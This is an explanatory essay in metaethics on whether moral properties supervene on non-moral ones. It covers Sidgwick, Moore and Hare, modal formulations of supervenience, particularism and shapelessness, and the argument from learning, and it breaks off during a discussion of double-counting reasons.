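# Whether moral properties are extra properties over and above their non-moral base: the supervenience debate in metaethics

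## What does it mean to say that the moral depends on the non-moral?

Metaethics is the study of what moral judgements are about and whether anything makes them true. One of its central problems is how the moral properties of an action, such as being right or wrong, relate to its non-moral features, including who did what, with what intention and with what result. Most philosophers agree that two actions cannot differ morally unless they also differ in their non-moral features. They call this relation supervenience. They disagree more about what follows from it. Some use it to argue that rightness is nothing over and above an action's non-moral features, and others use it to argue that there are no moral properties at all.

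The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces the idea with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. Suppose a second manager does exactly the same, with the same amount, method, trust from customers, use of the money, and consequences, however distant. If someone claimed that the second embezzlement was right, we would naturally ask what was different about it. Perhaps the client had secretly agreed, or the money paid for a child's operation. But those would be non-moral differences, which the description has already excluded. Without any such difference, the claim is more puzzling than a bold moral opinion, because it is hard to see what the speaker could mean.

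This holds whether or not embezzlement is wrong. Someone who thinks the first manager did nothing wrong has just as much reason to think the same of the second.

The match has to be thorough, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) describes a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* molecule for molecule. The copy has the same size, shape and arrangement of colours as the original, but it is still a forgery and would fetch less at auction, because authenticity and price depend on the canvas's history. The wrongness of an action may likewise depend on promises and relationships outside the action itself, so the second manager has to match the first in circumstances as well as in behaviour.

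### Sidgwick, Moore and Hare

Henry Sidgwick approached the idea before it had a name, by contrasting morality with physics in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907). If we ask why one region of space contains more matter than the region next to it, we can only cite an earlier arrangement of matter, which needs explaining just as much. However far back we go, we end at something that merely happened to be so. Sidgwick wrote that "we cannot admit a similar unexplained variation" in right and wrong. An action cannot be right for one person and wrong for another unless their natures or circumstances differ in a way that we can regard as a reasonable ground for the difference in their duties. Sidgwick valued this principle mainly as a guard against self-deception, since people who want to do something easily persuade themselves that they ought to. He did not think it could settle what is right, because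 conscientious people could each sincerely will that everyone follow their principles and still disagree about what to do.

In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, G. E. Moore (1922) asked what people are defending when they insist that goodness is not subjective, and thought that "objective" was the wrong word for it. Suppose "better" meant "more favoured by evolution". Goodness would then be objective, yet people who object to subjective theories would object to this one too, because the same type of creature would count as worse under other natural laws. Moore concluded that they want goodness to depend solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing that has it. If one thing is good to a certain degree, anything exactly like it must be good to the same degree, even in a universe with quite different causal laws, just as an exact duplicate of a yellow patch would have to be yellow there. Moore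 made this claim only about goodness and beauty. On his account, right and wrong only stand in some fixed relation to a value of this kind.

Moore added that although goodness depends only on a thing's intrinsic properties, it is not itself one of them. A list of all a thing's intrinsic properties would describe it completely without mentioning its value, whereas a description of a yellow patch that omitted its colour would be incomplete, because yellowness is intrinsic. Anyone who holds both claims needs to explain how a thing's nature can fix a property that a full description of that nature leaves out. Moore admitted that he had no explanation and did not know what kind of necessity was involved, except that it did not seem to be logical necessity.

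R. M. Hare brought the word "supervenience" into print in this sense in 1952, though he later recalled hearing it in Oxford in the 1940s. In a passage reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination*, Hare held that one cannot call St Francis a good man and also maintain that another man might have been in exactly the same circumstances, behaved in exactly the same way, and differed only in not being good. This is a constraint on what a speaker may consistently say, whereas Moore's claim was about the things themselves. Someone who doubts that moral properties exist can still accept Hare's constraint.

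### Weak, strong and global supervenience

Philosophers state these claims more exactly using possible worlds. A possible world is a way things might have been, complete in every detail. "The manager might have resisted the temptation" specifies only one such detail and leaves almost everything else open, including the weather that day and the number of stars in the galaxy. The actual world, which includes the whole universe, is also a possible world.

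Let M be the set of moral properties and B the set of base properties, meaning the non-moral ones on which the moral ones supervene. The sign □ means "in every possible world", ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". Weak supervenience is then the claim:

□ ∀x ∀F∈M [ Fx → ∃G∈B ( Gx ∧ ∀y (Gy → Fy) ) ]

In words: in any world, if something has a moral property F, it also has some base property G, and everything in that world with G has F. Strong supervenience differs by a single symbol:

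□ ∀x ∀F∈M [ Fx → ∃G∈B ( Gx ∧ □ ∀y (Gy → Fy) ) ]

The extra □ carries the guarantee from one world to all of them. Whatever has G, in any world, has F.

To see the difference, suppose the manager's embezzlement produces more happiness than any alternative but breaks Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. Now take two worlds that are alike in every non-moral detail. In the "utilitarian world", whatever maximises happiness is right, so the embezzlement is right. In the "Kantian world", an action is right only if it satisfies the categorical imperative, so the embezzlement is wrong. Weak supervenience allows this pair of worlds because it only requires exact non-moral duplicates to match morally within each world, and here they do. Strong supervenience rules the pair out because it also requires duplicates in different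 worlds to match, and the embezzlement is right in one world and wrong in the other.

Hare later wrote that he had meant only the weak claim. But if duplicates in different worlds may differ morally, something should explain why duplicates in the same world may not, and Simon Blackburn built an argument against moral realism on that demand. Sometimes such an explanation is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on supervenience gives the example of two people who assert exactly the same propositions. Within one world, either both have said something true or neither has. In different worlds, one may speak truly and the other falsely, because the facts they are talking about differ. The utilitarian and Kantian worlds are alike in all their non-moral facts, so no non-moral difference could explain the moral difference between them in this way.

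Global supervenience compares whole worlds instead of individual actions. Write B(w) for the pattern of base properties across a world w, and M(w) for the pattern of moral properties:

∀w₁ ∀w₂ [ B(w₁) = B(w₂) → M(w₁) = M(w₂) ]

Strong supervenience entails both global and weak supervenience. Whether global supervenience entails strong supervenience depends on what the base contains. Suppose a thing is M just when it has P and something else in its world has Q. Two worlds with the same pattern of P and Q will then have the same pattern of M. But two individuals in different worlds can both have P and lack Q, while only one is M because only its world contains something else with Q. The entailment fails here because the base leaves out relations between things. The base in the embezzlement case already includes those relations.

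The formulas require a single base property that guarantees the moral one, which is more than the slogan "no moral difference without a base difference" requires. Suppose the base contains just two properties, P and Q. Two things cannot differ in whether they are both P and Q without differing in P or in Q, so the combination supervenes on the base by the slogan's standard. But neither P alone nor Q alone guarantees the combination. The formulas and the slogan are equivalent only if the base also contains everything that can be built from its members with "not", "and", "or" and "every", including infinitely long combinations. Some philosophers doubt that every such construction is a real property, and this doubt bears on arguments that identify rightness with a base property.

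### What belongs in the base?

The properties that moral properties supervene on are hard to specify. The usual answer is the natural properties, roughly those that the sciences study. But if supernatural beings are even possible, two worlds could be alike in every natural respect and differ in how such beings treat one another, which might well make a moral difference. Nick Zangwill raises a related problem in *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties*. If there is a God, God's goodness presumably depends on God's mental states, which may fall outside anything science could study.

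"Non-moral" seems safer, since a difference between supernatural beings is still a non-moral difference, but it creates a problem if goodness simply is pleasantness, as some philosophers think. Pleasantness would then be a moral property, because it would be the same property as goodness. Suppose also that pleasantness is a basic feature of experience that can vary while everything else stays fixed. Two situations could then differ only in how pleasant they are, which would be a moral difference without a non-moral one. The theory may be false, but a definition of supervenience should not rule it out in advance. Widening the base to include every property avoids the problem but makes supervenience trivial, since any moral difference is already a difference in some property.

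Frank Jackson avoids the problem by sorting words instead of properties. The base contains whatever properties descriptive words such as "round" or "accelerating" pick out, and the claim is that two things cannot differ in a way that evaluative words can state unless they also differ in those properties. "Pleasant" is a descriptive word, so pleasantness goes into the base even if it turns out to be goodness. The drawback, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is that a human language may lack words for some differences that matter morally. It is also unclear whether the distinction between describing and evaluating is a distinction between words or between ways of using them.

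The base must also exclude the property of being this very action, because otherwise no two actions could be duplicates. Moore made the same point about two patches of colour, which can be exactly alike although each is identical only with itself. Zangwill thinks that "non-moral" is too broad, because it includes the fact that 2 + 2 = 4, which cannot make a killing wrong. Zangwill's own base consists of mental states such as intentions, plus any physical or social facts that turn out to matter.

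None of these proposals has won general agreement. Jackson's comes closest to a neutral starting point, so the non-moral base of a case is best understood as the features one can describe without moral words. That is good enough for the embezzlement example, where the two managers have the same non-moral base under any of the proposals.

### Why believe it?

Philosophers have often treated supervenience as too obvious to need an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument for it in two parts that support each other.

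Part of the case for supervenience generalises from examples. A non-moral duplicate of a wrongful act of embezzlement would have to be just as wrong as the original, and the same is true of a genocide or a petty insult. Each example gives us a necessary connection between particular moral and non-moral features. An endless list of these connections would be unsatisfying as a theory, and a general supervenience thesis captures their common pattern.

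The other part is Sidgwick's ban on unexplained variation. We can accept that the universe just happened to begin in a certain state, but it is much harder to accept that cruelty just happens to be wrong in our world and might have been permissible with everything else the same. This favours strong over weak supervenience, because weak supervenience allows two worlds with the same non-moral base to have different moral principles, which is the kind of unexplained variation Sidgwick rules out.

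The argument from cases is only as good as our reactions to them, and a few philosophers distrust those reactions. Sidgwick's ban on unexplained moral variation has independent appeal, but it may commit its defenders to more than they want, because someone who rejects such variation can hardly accept an unexplained law against it.

The "cannot" can also express different strengths of necessity. Some truths are conceptually necessary, which means they hold because of what words or concepts mean, such as the truth that bachelors are unmarried. Others hold in every possible world, though nobody could learn them by reflecting on meanings. Philosophers call these metaphysically necessary. For example, scientists had to discover that gold atoms contain 79 protons, but no atom without 79 protons could have been a gold atom. Gideon Rosen has proposed a weaker kind, moral (or "normative") necessity,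 under which a truth need hold only in worlds that share our basic moral principles. On his proposal, the utilitarian and Kantian worlds might both be metaphysically possible.

Hare took supervenience to be a conceptual truth. If someone insists that two acts are alike in all other respects but that only one is right, we begin to wonder whether they know what "right" means. This reaction suggests that Hare is correct but does not settle the matter. We may suspect that the person misunderstands the word only because that is the kindest explanation of why they would deny something obvious, and the suspicion fades when they have arguments.

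A purely conceptual reading of strong supervenience is also too strong. If both boxes in the formula stand for conceptual necessity, then some non-moral description of the embezzlement entails by meaning alone that it was wrong, and a utilitarian who denied this would be misusing words. James Dreier's mixed reading avoids this problem. On this reading, it is a conceptual truth that anything with a moral property has some base property that guarantees the moral one, but the guarantee is metaphysical, and we may not know which base property provides it.

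### Covariation and explanation

Supervenience, however strong, means only that moral and non-moral features vary together, and it leaves open why they do. In an example adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a moral theory holds that embezzling is wrong for managers who wear aftershave and right for managers who do not. If applied consistently in every world, this theory satisfies strong supervenience. So does the theory that everyone ought always to do whatever one particular person wants. Supervenience requires only some non-moral difference between cases that differ morally, whereas Sidgwick had required a difference that could count as a reasonable ground.

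Supervenience does not establish which of two properties depends on the other. A square's area and the length of its sides each supervene on the other. Being red supervenes on not being red, since two things cannot differ in one without differing in the other, but not being red does not explain why anything is red.

When people say that the moral depends on the non-moral, they usually mean that non-moral facts ground moral facts, which is to say that the moral facts hold because of the non-moral ones. Most philosophers take grounding to be explanatory and to run in only one direction. Suppose a manager embezzles clients' money. The embezzlement is wrong because the manager betrayed the clients' trust and took their money, and its wrongness does not in turn ground the betrayal. Features that ground an action's rightness are called right-making, and those that ground its wrongness, such as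 the betrayal here, are called wrong-making.

Zangwill argues that a principle of this kind, the Because Constraint, is essential to moral thinking. If Caligula acted badly, something made his act bad, perhaps his pleasure in causing pain for its own sake. Anyone who judges the act bad should think that something made it bad, but they need not have a theory of what all bad acts have in common. The same is true in law and sport. A car is illegally parked because of where and when its owner left it, and a player is offside because of something about their position.

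On Zangwill's view, a feature can also ground an action's wrongness without guaranteeing it, because something else might have defeated that feature. Taking a client's money, for example, might have been permissible if it had been the only way to pay a hostage's ransom. To guarantee wrongness, the wrong-making feature must be combined with the absence of everything that would have overridden it, but those absences are not what makes the embezzlement wrong. A guarantee also need not include anything that makes the thing good or wrong. If God necessarily approves of all and only good things, then God's approval guarantees that a thing is good, although many philosophers would deny that it makes the thing good. Zangwill accepts that the relation between grounding and supervenience is controversial, but the example of divine approval shows that something can correlate perfectly with goodness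 without explaining it.

### Does rightness add anything?

Fixing the non-moral facts also fixes the moral facts. Saul Kripke illustrated this sort of relation with a God who has no further work to do after fixing the base facts. If rightness is a different property from every property in the base, it is hard to see why it should not count as one more thing in the world, even though this dependence makes it tempting to call rightness nothing over and above the base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on supervenience describes the same disagreement in debates about minds and brains and about wholes and their parts, and reports Peter van Inwagen's complaint that people who say "nothing over and above" never explain what they mean by it.

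Supervenience alone does not settle whether rightness adds anything to the non-moral features of right actions. Expressivists think that moral judgements express attitudes or plans, and error theorists think that nothing has the properties such judgements ascribe, so both would say that the question rests on a mistake. Those who accept the question give three main answers, and the first two are compatible.

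1. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy and Margaret Little deny that any general principle links non-moral features to moral verdicts, and in its strongest form their view is that right actions have no non-moral pattern in common.
2. Non-naturalists, from Moore to Zangwill, hold that moral properties are further properties, which depend on the non-moral features of things without being identical or reducible to any of them.
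3. Reductive realists such as Jackson hold that rightness is itself a pattern in the non-moral, so that a person who knew every non-moral fact about the embezzlement would already know, under another description, the fact that it was wrong.

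## Could right actions have nothing non-moral in common?

Most moral theories name something that all right actions share. Utilitarians think it is producing the most happiness, and Kantians think it is satisfying the categorical imperative. Particularists doubt there is any such feature. They reject general moral principles because a feature that counts in favour of one action may be irrelevant to another, or even count against it.

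Pleasure is the usual example. It normally makes an outing better, but Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, holds that the pleasure people take in watching a hanging makes the hanging morally worse. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, answers that we only need a more careful principle: non-sadistic pleasure always counts in favour of an action, and sadistic pleasure always counts against it. A particularist will then look for an exception to the new principle, and it is hard to say in advance whether particularists will run out of exceptions before their opponents run out of refinements. Dancy has also put the view more cautiously in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, saying that there may be some moral principles, but that moral thinking does not depend on them and they are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need.

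Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains how particularism leads to shapelessness, the thesis that the actions a moral word applies to have no non-moral pattern in common. If all right actions, and no others, maximised happiness, it would be a true principle that maximising happiness is right, and someone could codify morality. So particularists, who think there are no true principles of this kind, must also deny that right actions share a non-moral feature. The argument has a small gap, because right actions might share a non-moral feature that is too complicated for anyone to state as a principle.

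Someone can accept shapelessness and still reject particularism. W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, not harming others and repaying kindness, with no fixed order of priority among them. As Hooker points out, Ross's followers can agree with particularists that permissible actions have nothing in common except being permissible. If the duties had a strict order, permissible actions would share the feature of complying with one long principle: never do A, never do B unless necessary to avoid doing A, and so on. Without that order, we have to judge in each case which duty matters most. But unlike Dancy, Ross's followers hold that some features always count for an action or always count against it.

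Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who accepts shapelessness must also accept particularism. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, disagrees, because there could be several hedged principles of the form "all else equal, actions with this feature are good" whose cited features have nothing in common. Ross's theory seems to be an example, which makes Roberts's claim hard to accept for a word as general as "right".

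### Outsiders and games

The best-known case for shapelessness comes from John McDowell. As Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, McDowell's opponents thought that a word like "cruel" has a descriptive part and an evaluative part, so that someone could master the descriptive part without making any evaluations. An outsider might try to do this by recording the non-moral features of every action a community calls "cruel", while taking no interest in the concerns behind the word. McDowell suggests that however long the record, there may be no non-moral way of grouping just those actions together. The outsider would then have no basis for predicting whether the next action will count as cruel.

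Margaret Little's examples, which Väyrynen quotes, make this easier to imagine. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to forget a friend when inviting people to a party, but it is not cruel for a doctor to cause pain when drawing fluid from a patient's spine. Little thinks we can say what the cruel actions have in common only by using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin makes a similar point about kindness. Refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it might be cruel, but it might be kind if the refusal is meant to protect the child's teeth. Sharing might be kinder still if someone has just hurt the child's feelings, and further details could keep changing the verdict indefinitely.

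Tsu adds a case from Chinese tradition, in which an elderly son puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch several such performances, notice everything they have in common, and still have no idea why they are acts of filial piety.

Väyrynen distinguishes the modest claim that the meaning of "cruel" does not contain a non-moral description of cruel actions from the ambitious claim that cruel actions share no non-moral pattern, even one that only moral inquiry could discover. The outsider's failure in such cases is much better evidence for the modest claim, since a person can miss a pattern that is there. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess might watch a dozen games and still be unable to predict which positions the players will call checkmate, although checkmate has an exact definition. McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against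 shapelessness, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the ambitious claim in the literature.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of games offers more positive support. He thought that games resemble one another as members of a family do, through many overlapping similarities rather than one feature they all share. Chess and tennis both have a winner, and tennis and throwing a ball against a wall both take physical skill, but throwing a ball against a wall has no winner and chess takes no physical skill. If "right" works the same way, one right action may resemble a second, and the second a third, without all three sharing any non-moral feature.

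### Does supervenience already supply a pattern?

It can seem that supervenience refutes shapelessness at once. Let D₁ be a complete non-moral description of a world in which some action is right, D₂ a complete description of another such world, and so on through all the possibilities. If supervenience holds across possible worlds, each description guarantees the verdict, and we can join them together:

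An action is right if and only if D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or …

All right actions then share the property of being on this list. But supervenience does not require the list to follow any pattern. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, the leading critics of shapelessness, accept that supervenience alone would allow the cases to be grouped at random.

Dancy gives three reasons for denying that such a list amounts to a set of principles (quoted in Sukristiono 2025, *Debunking Moral Generalism*). First, each entry describes a case so fully that the case will almost certainly never recur, and "a principle that has only one instance is worse than useless". Second, the entries include every irrelevant detail, such as the time and place of the action, so they do not pick out what made it right. Third, nobody could know the list, so nobody could use it as a guide. Tsu, in later work that Sukristiono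 discusses, goes further, holding that a generalisation with one instance is really a verdict on that single case.

Generalists, who believe in moral principles, can answer that each case on the list has duplicates in other possible worlds. Sukristiono replies that such duplicates would still differ in which world they belong to. That cannot be right, because if belonging to a particular world were part of the non-moral base, no two actions in different worlds could match, and strong supervenience would be uninformative. So Tsu's claim that each entry has only one instance is doubtful, but Dancy's other objections do not depend on it. An entry with many duplicates in other worlds would still not help anyone decide what to do, and its right-making features would still be hard to pick out from the irrelevant ones.

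Little argues that the complete descriptions on the list are useless for explaining why an action is cruel, and borrows an example from Hilary Putnam to illustrate this. A square peg goes through a square hole but not through a round one. We could describe the position of every atom in one peg and work out that it will pass through one particular hole, but we would miss what all such cases have in common, which is the shape of the pegs and holes.

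This is a good objection to the list, but it does not support shapelessness. Squareness is a feature of how the atoms are arranged, and we can describe it in purely physical terms. If cruelty were like squareness, cruel actions would share a non-moral pattern that is invisible in the fine detail. The same reply applies to an example that McNaughton and Rawling use in *Naturalism and Normativity*. Tin openers are physical objects, but physics has no category for them, and reasons may likewise make no sense as a group from a descriptive standpoint. Yet tin openers share a non-moral feature, since people use them to open tins. A generalist can agree that right actions seem to have nothing in common when described in the vocabulary of physics, and still look for a pattern in people's intentions, relationships and needs.

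The generalist might also shorten the list by leaving out irrelevant details. The entry for the embezzlement would then mention only the betrayal and the taking of the money. These features could occur again, and they would explain why the action was wrong. But they do not guarantee wrongness, as the example of the hostage's ransom showed. To restore the guarantee, the entry would have to exclude everything that could override the betrayal, and supervenience gives us no reason to think that the list of exclusions is finite. Generalists therefore need another argument to get from supervenience to a pattern.

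### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from how moral judgements respond to non-moral information. We learn that someone broke a promise and conclude that the action was wrong. We then learn that breaking it was the only way to save a life, and decide that it was right. Later we discover that many more people died as a result, and return to our original view. Sukristiono reconstructs the paper's argument against shapelessness in detail, and López de Sa (2008) quotes it at length in *Defending "Restricted Particularism" from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*. It runs roughly as follows.

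1. The non-moral facts fix which actions are right.
2. People can understand the word "right" and apply it to actions they have never come across before.
3. They are finite creatures who learned the word from a finite number of examples.
4. If the connection between the non-moral facts and rightness were random, no finite set of examples could show a learner how to go on to new cases.
5. So right actions must have some non-moral pattern in common, which learners latch on to.

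Both sides accept step 1, which is supervenience, and the argument depends mostly on the fourth step. A random list of a thousand telephone numbers does not help anyone predict the next one, and memorising it would not show any understanding. But Jackson, Pettit and Smith count as a "pattern" anything that makes it possible to go on from a large enough set of examples to new ones, even if it is extremely complex.

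Jackson, Pettit and Smith use this undemanding notion to answer Wittgenstein. Suppose that every game has at least one of the features F₁, F₂ and F₃, but no one of these belongs to every game. All games then have the property of being F₁ or F₂ or F₃, which Jackson, Pettit and Smith call a disjunctive commonality. An obvious objection is that any group of things shares a feature in this sense. If chess, tennis, bridge and hopscotch were the only games, they would all have the property of being chess or tennis or bridge or hopscotch. Tsu replies on their behalf that a list of features is less trivial than a list of games. If someone invented a fifth game, the list of features might help us recognise it as a game, but the list of games would not.

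The features must also belong only to games. Wars have winners and plumbing takes physical skill, so the overlapping similarities that Wittgenstein pointed to would not be enough. Each item on the list would have to be a combination of features that occurs only in games. Nobody has produced such a list for "game", let alone for "right". Jackson, Pettit and Smith infer that it exists from the fact that people manage to learn the word.

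They also try to rule out three replies the particularist might give. If there is a pattern but we cannot know it, then as far as we can tell the connection is random, and how anyone learns the word is just as mysterious. If the pattern consists in something like generosity or justice, then those supervene on the non-moral facts too, and the same argument applies to them. And if the pattern is too complex for us to grasp completely, partial knowledge of it still supports some moral generalisations.

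### Do learners need a shared feature?

Jay Garfield objects, according to Tsu, that a pattern could explain how we learn a word only if it were short and clear enough for us to learn. If there were such a pattern, it would be odd that nobody has managed to state it. But people learn many things they cannot state. English speakers say "a big red bus" and not "a red big bus", and they order new adjectives correctly, although few could give the rule. Our failure to state a pattern in right actions is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

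Garfield's objection is more damaging to another claim made by Jackson, Pettit and Smith. According to Sukristiono, they argue that knowing a pattern requires forming a concept of it, and that forming a concept always involves putting things into language, so we must be able to express any pattern we know as a moral generalisation. The example of the adjectives suggests instead that people may follow a pattern in right actions without being able to turn it into principles, which would suit Dancy's cautious version of particularism.

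In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy denies that learning from examples requires the kind of similarity that only a generalist can accept. He appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people take less time to identify a robin as a bird than to identify a penguin as one. Rosch's explanation was that people learn the features of typical birds, which atypical birds may lack. On this view, people can learn what a bird is without detecting anything that all birds have in common.

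This shows that learners may not need a checklist of features that every instance satisfies, but it does not by itself answer the argument from learning. If we recognise penguins by their resemblance to typical birds, then all birds share the property of resembling typical birds closely enough, and a learner can use this property to classify new cases. That is a pattern by the undemanding standard of Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Dancy could reply that moral resemblance is different, because forgetting to invite someone to a party resembles kicking a dog only to someone who already sees both as cruel. This reply might rescue shapelessness, but the idea comes from McDowell, and experiments about robins and penguins do not support it.

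Tsu also draws on John Horty's work on default reasoning, in which further information can overturn a conclusion. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we infer that Tweety flies, but we withdraw that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu thinks that competence with the word "bird" consists in knowing such defaults and when they fail. But the inference in this example goes in the wrong direction, from the fact that Tweety is a bird to one of Tweety's features, whereas someone learning the word "bird" has to infer from an animal's features that it is a bird.

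Broken promises are a better example for Tsu's purposes. We conclude by default that breaking a promise is wrong, and withdraw the conclusion when we learn that breaking it saved a life. But we still need to explain how a learner recognises an exception that nobody has pointed out before. If learners rely on a limited stock of exceptions, we could in principle build the exceptions into the description, and right actions would have a complicated non-moral pattern. If the exceptions have no limit and nothing in common, the problem of how learners get from finitely many examples to new cases remains. Default reasoning is a plausible account of how people think about promises, but it doesn't settle whether right actions have anything non-moral in common.

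### Do moral words have to follow non-moral similarities?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith also give an argument that does not rely on learning. They regard it as a platitude that predicates apply because of how things are. If someone defends abortion and opposes infanticide, we expect them to point to a difference between the two. If someone objects to contraception because it is unnatural, we ask why they do not object to wearing spectacles. Tsu reports their conclusion that if right actions had nothing in common at the non-moral level, it would be incredible that we apply the same word to all of them and to nothing else.

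Tsu divides the platitude into two claims. The first is that the same moral word applies to two things that are similar in non-moral respects unless there is a good reason why not. The second is that the same moral word does not apply to two dissimilar things unless there is a good reason why it should. Only the second claim conflicts with shapelessness, and the examples of abortion and contraception do not support it, since both examples involve treating similar things differently. Tax evasion and torture are very different, yet we do not usually expect people to justify calling both wrong on that ground. Neither claim follows from supervenience, which concerns only exact duplicates.

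Tsu also offers jade as a counterexample. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition and sometimes in colour. People nonetheless apply it consistently to both minerals and to nothing else. Generalists will say that all jade shares the property of being jadeite or nephrite, which Tsu dismisses as trivial. But anyone who can recognise the two minerals can use this disjunction to classify a stone that nobody has seen before, which they couldn't do with a list of individual stones. By Tsu's own earlier distinction, it is therefore the less trivial kind of disjunction. If rightness were like jade, a learner could master it by learning two non-moral kinds, and it would not be shapeless.

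Tsu has a stronger point about what counts as similar. Jadeite and nephrite are alike by some standards and unlike by others, so the platitude has no definite content until someone specifies a standard. Tsu suggests that right actions might turn out to be similar by some suitable standard, which would make shapelessness consistent with the platitude. But if we could state that standard without moral words, right actions would have a non-moral similarity and shapelessness would be false, so the suggestion helps only if the standard is itself moral. Tsu returned to the argument in *Can the Canberrans' Supervenience Argument Refute Shapeless Moral Particularism?* (2016) and remarked that nobody had yet given a compelling answer to it.

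### Could the pattern be in us?

On McDowell's view, people instead learn moral words by coming to share a way of life with other speakers, including a sense of what is outrageous, what is funny and what counts as a rebuke. The foreigner who watches the dancing son lacks the outlook from which the dance appears as piety, not information about the dance. If McDowell is right, people can agree about new cases because they have come to respond alike, even if the actions have nothing non-moral in common.

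Jackson, Pettit and Smith call this kind of view "restricted particularism". They point out that it gives right actions another kind of non-moral pattern, because the actions all produce a certain response in people like us, and psychology can describe that response. But they reject the view, arguing that when we ask someone to treat abortion and infanticide alike, we mean that the two actions are themselves similar, not that they affect us similarly.

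López de Sa defends restricted particularism using David Lewis's theory of value. Lewis held that a thing is good if and only if we are disposed to value it under appropriately reflective conditions. To value something is to desire to desire it, and "we" means the speaker and everyone whose dispositions are relevantly like the speaker's. If our dispositions had been different, different things would have been good, so the good things in different possible worlds may have nothing in common except their relation to the people who value them there.

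Lewis's theory seems to make disagreement impossible. If I value something and you do not, I could be right to say "it is good" and you could be right to say "it is not good", just as one visitor to a museum can be tired while another is not. López de Sa answers that anyone who uses the word "good" assumes that their listeners have relevantly similar dispositions. If they do, the two remarks contradict each other. López de Sa then argues that similarities between the actions themselves will matter in such a conversation, because the speakers respond alike.

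The defence against the charge about disagreement is convincing, but the further step does not follow. Two people with the same dispositions will give the same verdict on any one action, but those dispositions might be erratic, so they might not give similar verdicts on similar actions. López de Sa must also assume that people's responses follow similarities between actions. That is probably true of most people most of the time, but assuming it comes close to conceding that the actions have a pattern.

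Restricted particularism is in any case weaker than the original view. López de Sa is inclined to accept the original argument from learning and defends only the claim that the pattern involves our responses. To defend full shapelessness, a particularist would have to say that we cannot describe the relevant responses or conditions without moral words, perhaps because "appropriately reflective" already means reflecting as one ought to. Väyrynen agrees that such a theory would imply shapelessness, but notes that the theory is more controversial than shapelessness itself.

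### Understanding "right" and knowing what is right

The argument from learning has a weakness that these replies mostly don't address. A utilitarian and a Kantian may both fully understand the word "right" yet apply it to different actions, so at least one of them must be making mistakes. Väyrynen makes the general point that competent speakers can be wrong about what a word applies to. Learning to use the word therefore cannot consist in coming to recognize whatever right actions really have in common. At most, the argument shows that the actions a given person *calls* right follow a pattern.

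Jackson, Pettit and Smith could repair the argument by starting from moral knowledge. If people can often tell, and not by luck, whether an action of an unfamiliar kind really is right, their success would be hard to explain unless right actions had a pattern that people could follow. The repaired argument is stronger, but it needs a premise that sceptics about moral knowledge reject and that supervenience does not support. The original premise about competence is also open to doubt. Tsu mentions the suggestion, based on experimental philosophy, that people have no clear moral concepts, only a mixed set of dispositions to make incoherent judgements, though Tsu's own defence of shapelessness does not rely on it.

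The argument also assumes that learners could in principle describe whatever feature they recognize without using the word they are learning. This is doubtful even outside ethics. Väyrynen suggests that we may be unable to say what all painful experiences have in common without using "painful" or an equivalent, yet children learn that word easily enough. The same may be true of some terms in biology, where an anatomical structure can keep its role in development even when the genes and cells that produce it change. Väyrynen concludes that shapelessness, if it exists, is not peculiar to moral words and would show at most that what they refer to cannot be reduced to something else.

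A particularist can use these examples to say that when we learn to tell right from wrong, we learn to recognise rightness itself. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that particularism would then be Moore's old doctrine that moral properties are of their own kind, and that presenting it as new is, in a phrase López de Sa quotes, "false advertising". This complaint is about originality and does not show that Moore was wrong. But the particularist would have to accept two things. We can notice that the embezzlement was wrong only by noticing such things as the betrayal and the missing money, so someone who learns to recognise wrongness itself must do so through non-moral features that, on this view, have no pattern of their own. Rightness would also have to be a property over and above everything in an action's non-moral base.

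## Does counting rightness as a further property count the same thing twice?

Anyone who can save a drowning child has an excellent reason to do so, which is that the child will live. Saving the child would also be right. If rightness is a property over and above the action's non-moral features, the rescuer might seem to have two reasons when we would naturally count only one.

Two objections to non-naturalism start from the thought that it counts the same thing twice, and they are easily confused. The first is about reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an action. If saving a life is already the reason to act, the action's rightness cannot be a second reason. The second, from Frank Jackson's *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), is about the property itself. It holds that an action's non-moral features already justify it, so a moral property beyond them would be idle.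 A non-naturalist could accept the first objection and say that rightness is a further property that gives nobody a reason to do anything. But this would strengthen Jackson's objection, because a property that gives no reasons looks even more idle than one that does.

### Where would the extra weight come from?

Philosophers often compare reasons to weights on a pair of scales. Suppose Anna can drive a neighbour to hospital for an operation, but only by breaking a promise to help her brother move house and missing a concert. The neighbour's need is a moral reason to drive, with a weight of 5. The promise is a moral reason against driving, with a weight of 4, and the concert is a personal reason against it, with a weight of 2. For simplicity, assume that an action is right when the moral reasons favour it on balance.

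| What Anna counts | For driving | Against driving |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reasons only | 5 | 4 |
| Moral reasons and the concert | 5 | 6 |
| All of these, plus rightness as a reason of weight 2 | 7 | 6 |

Driving is right, because the moral reasons favour it by 5 to 4. Once Anna includes the concert, she has more reason overall to stay. If she then counts the rightness of driving as a reason in itself, she again has more reason to drive.

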